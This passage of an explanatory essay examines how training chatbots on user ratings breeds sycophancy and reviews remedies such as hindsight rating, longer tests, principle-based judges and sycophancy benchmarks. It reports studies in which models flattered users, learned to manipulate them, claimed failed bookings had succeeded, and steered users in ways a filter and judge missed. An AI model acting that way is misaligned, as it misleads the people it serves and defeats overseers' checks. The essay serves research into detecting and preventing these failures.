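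It isn't certain that the agreeable chatbot made people's judgement worse in the live conversations, because nobody knew who had been right in each conflict. Two of the experiments avoided this problem by using invented situations based on online posts whose readers had blamed the writer. The effects there were larger, with participants feeling 43% to 62% more in the right after reading agreeable replies, but those participants only imagined themselves in the conflict. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may account for part of the difference.

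In another experiment, according to Lee (2026) in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, the psychologists Braeden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. The default chatbot's effects were close to those of the validating one.

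### The case for trusting users

Users know things that annotators and developers don't, such as what they were trying to do and whether a reply helped. A developer that overrides their ratings may just be imposing its own taste. Thumbs ratings also help find faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that revealed the problem with GPT-4o within days of its release.

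Quick ratings sometimes reflect more than a user's immediate reaction. Chai raised 30-day retention by using predictions of immediate user behaviour, and Meta's users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. If people return to products that help them, a quick rating that predicts retention also indirectly measures benefit.

The assumption that people return to what helps them is weak, because they can do so only if they eventually find out whether a reply helped and connect the result with the reply. A programmer whose code keeps failing will notice and can change tools. But someone who never apologises to a friend will not see how the friendship would have gone if they had, and may remember the chatbot as understanding. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the replies that made people less willing to repair a relationship also made them more willing to use the chatbot again.

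That is evidence that retention and benefit conflict in one kind of conversation. But it covers only people's stated intentions after a single session, not whether they came back or how their relationships turned out. A decisive test would assign people to chatbots for several months and track how much they used them and how their lives went. Until such a test is done, retention is a more credible measure of benefit for coding than for companionship or personal advice.

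### Rating in hindsight

If people rate advice too early, one remedy is to have them rate it after seeing its outcome. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the outcome, shows it to an evaluator, who can be a person or a language model, and trains on the resulting rating.

Suppose a shopper asks whether a cheap laptop can run a certain program. One reply wrongly says it can, and another correctly says it can't and recommends a more expensive laptop. If the shopper rated them immediately, the first would get five stars and the second three. But if the shopper first sees a simulation in which the cheap laptop arrives and the program doesn't run, the second reply gets the higher rating. The model then can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes, because the shopper doesn't have to predict how the purchase will turn out.

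Simulating the outcome works best where it follows from known facts, as in shopping. Simulating how a user's sister will respond to an apology is mostly guesswork, and a policy could learn to exploit the simulator's errors as it would a reward model's. Developers could also ask real users for ratings a week or a month later, but they would get far fewer, mainly from people who still use the product.

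Asking users a different question may be easier than asking them later. In Hall and Hart's experiment, asking people immediately afterwards what they had learned favoured a different chatbot from asking which they enjoyed. People can also misjudge whether they have learned something, but ratings of learning are less likely to reward a chatbot for simply agreeing with them.

### Longer tests

A longer A/B test gives the novelty of a change time to wear off and some of its consequences time to appear. Retention can still rise for bad reasons, though, and the test is poor at detecting harm to a minority. Suppose a change affects 2% of users and cuts their 30-day retention from 30% to 20%. Overall retention falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and a team would need about 400,000 users in each group to get a margin of error that small.

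Teams should therefore look separately at the users most likely to be at risk, such as those who discuss self-harm or use the product for many hours a day, and measure something other than their activity.

Using long-term behaviour as a reward is riskier than using it as a check. Some researchers expect manipulation to become more serious when training optimises for long-term results, because changing what users want can then bring more reward. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. But training was unstable, so they suspect their method was too weak to show the effect.

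### Written principles as a reward

Developers can also have an AI judge score replies against written principles, so that users' moods don't affect the scores. In a small intervention of this kind, Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N sampling with the same Claude 2 reward model then selected less sycophantic replies, though it was still far from ideal. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that the unmodified reward model chose from 4,096 candidates were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred truthful replies.

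Instructions to the chatbot can also help. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a chatbot told not to simply agree gave 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions.

Principles can also promote sycophancy, so their wording matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They had an AI judge turn these values into grading criteria, then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with criteria that stressed the values than with criteria that played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A rubric that rewards support should therefore specify what to do when the user is wrong.

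Principles worked less well as a filter on user ratings. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version by checking them against a written constitution. This often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter had more trouble detecting as harmful. Mixing in standard safety data did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

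Writing down principles for a model may change little unless developers measure whether the model follows them. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update.

### Tests that can block a launch

A sycophancy test that could block a release would have filled the gap in OpenAI's process. Its blocking tests focused on malicious users, and it used tests of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. The only evidence against the release was testers' impressions, and OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable A/B test.

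Such tests are now practical. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' set contains 3,298 messages that invite inappropriate agreement, with notes on whether each claim is valid, so a model can't pass by contradicting everyone. Their automated grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. With all 3,298 messages, a team can detect a difference of about 2.4 points between two versions of a model, or less if it compares their replies message by message.

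Tests for sycophancy have to resemble actual use. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, so a team that tests its model without memory could miss a good part of the problem. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Passing a public benchmark is weak evidence of safety. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. An AI judge reading conversations like those used in training could detect open encouragement of harm, but it often missed subtler steering.

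A team that trains on user ratings should also test on its own users' conversations, with their permission. It can send the model the same message with different user histories and have people read the pairs of responses in which the advice differs most.
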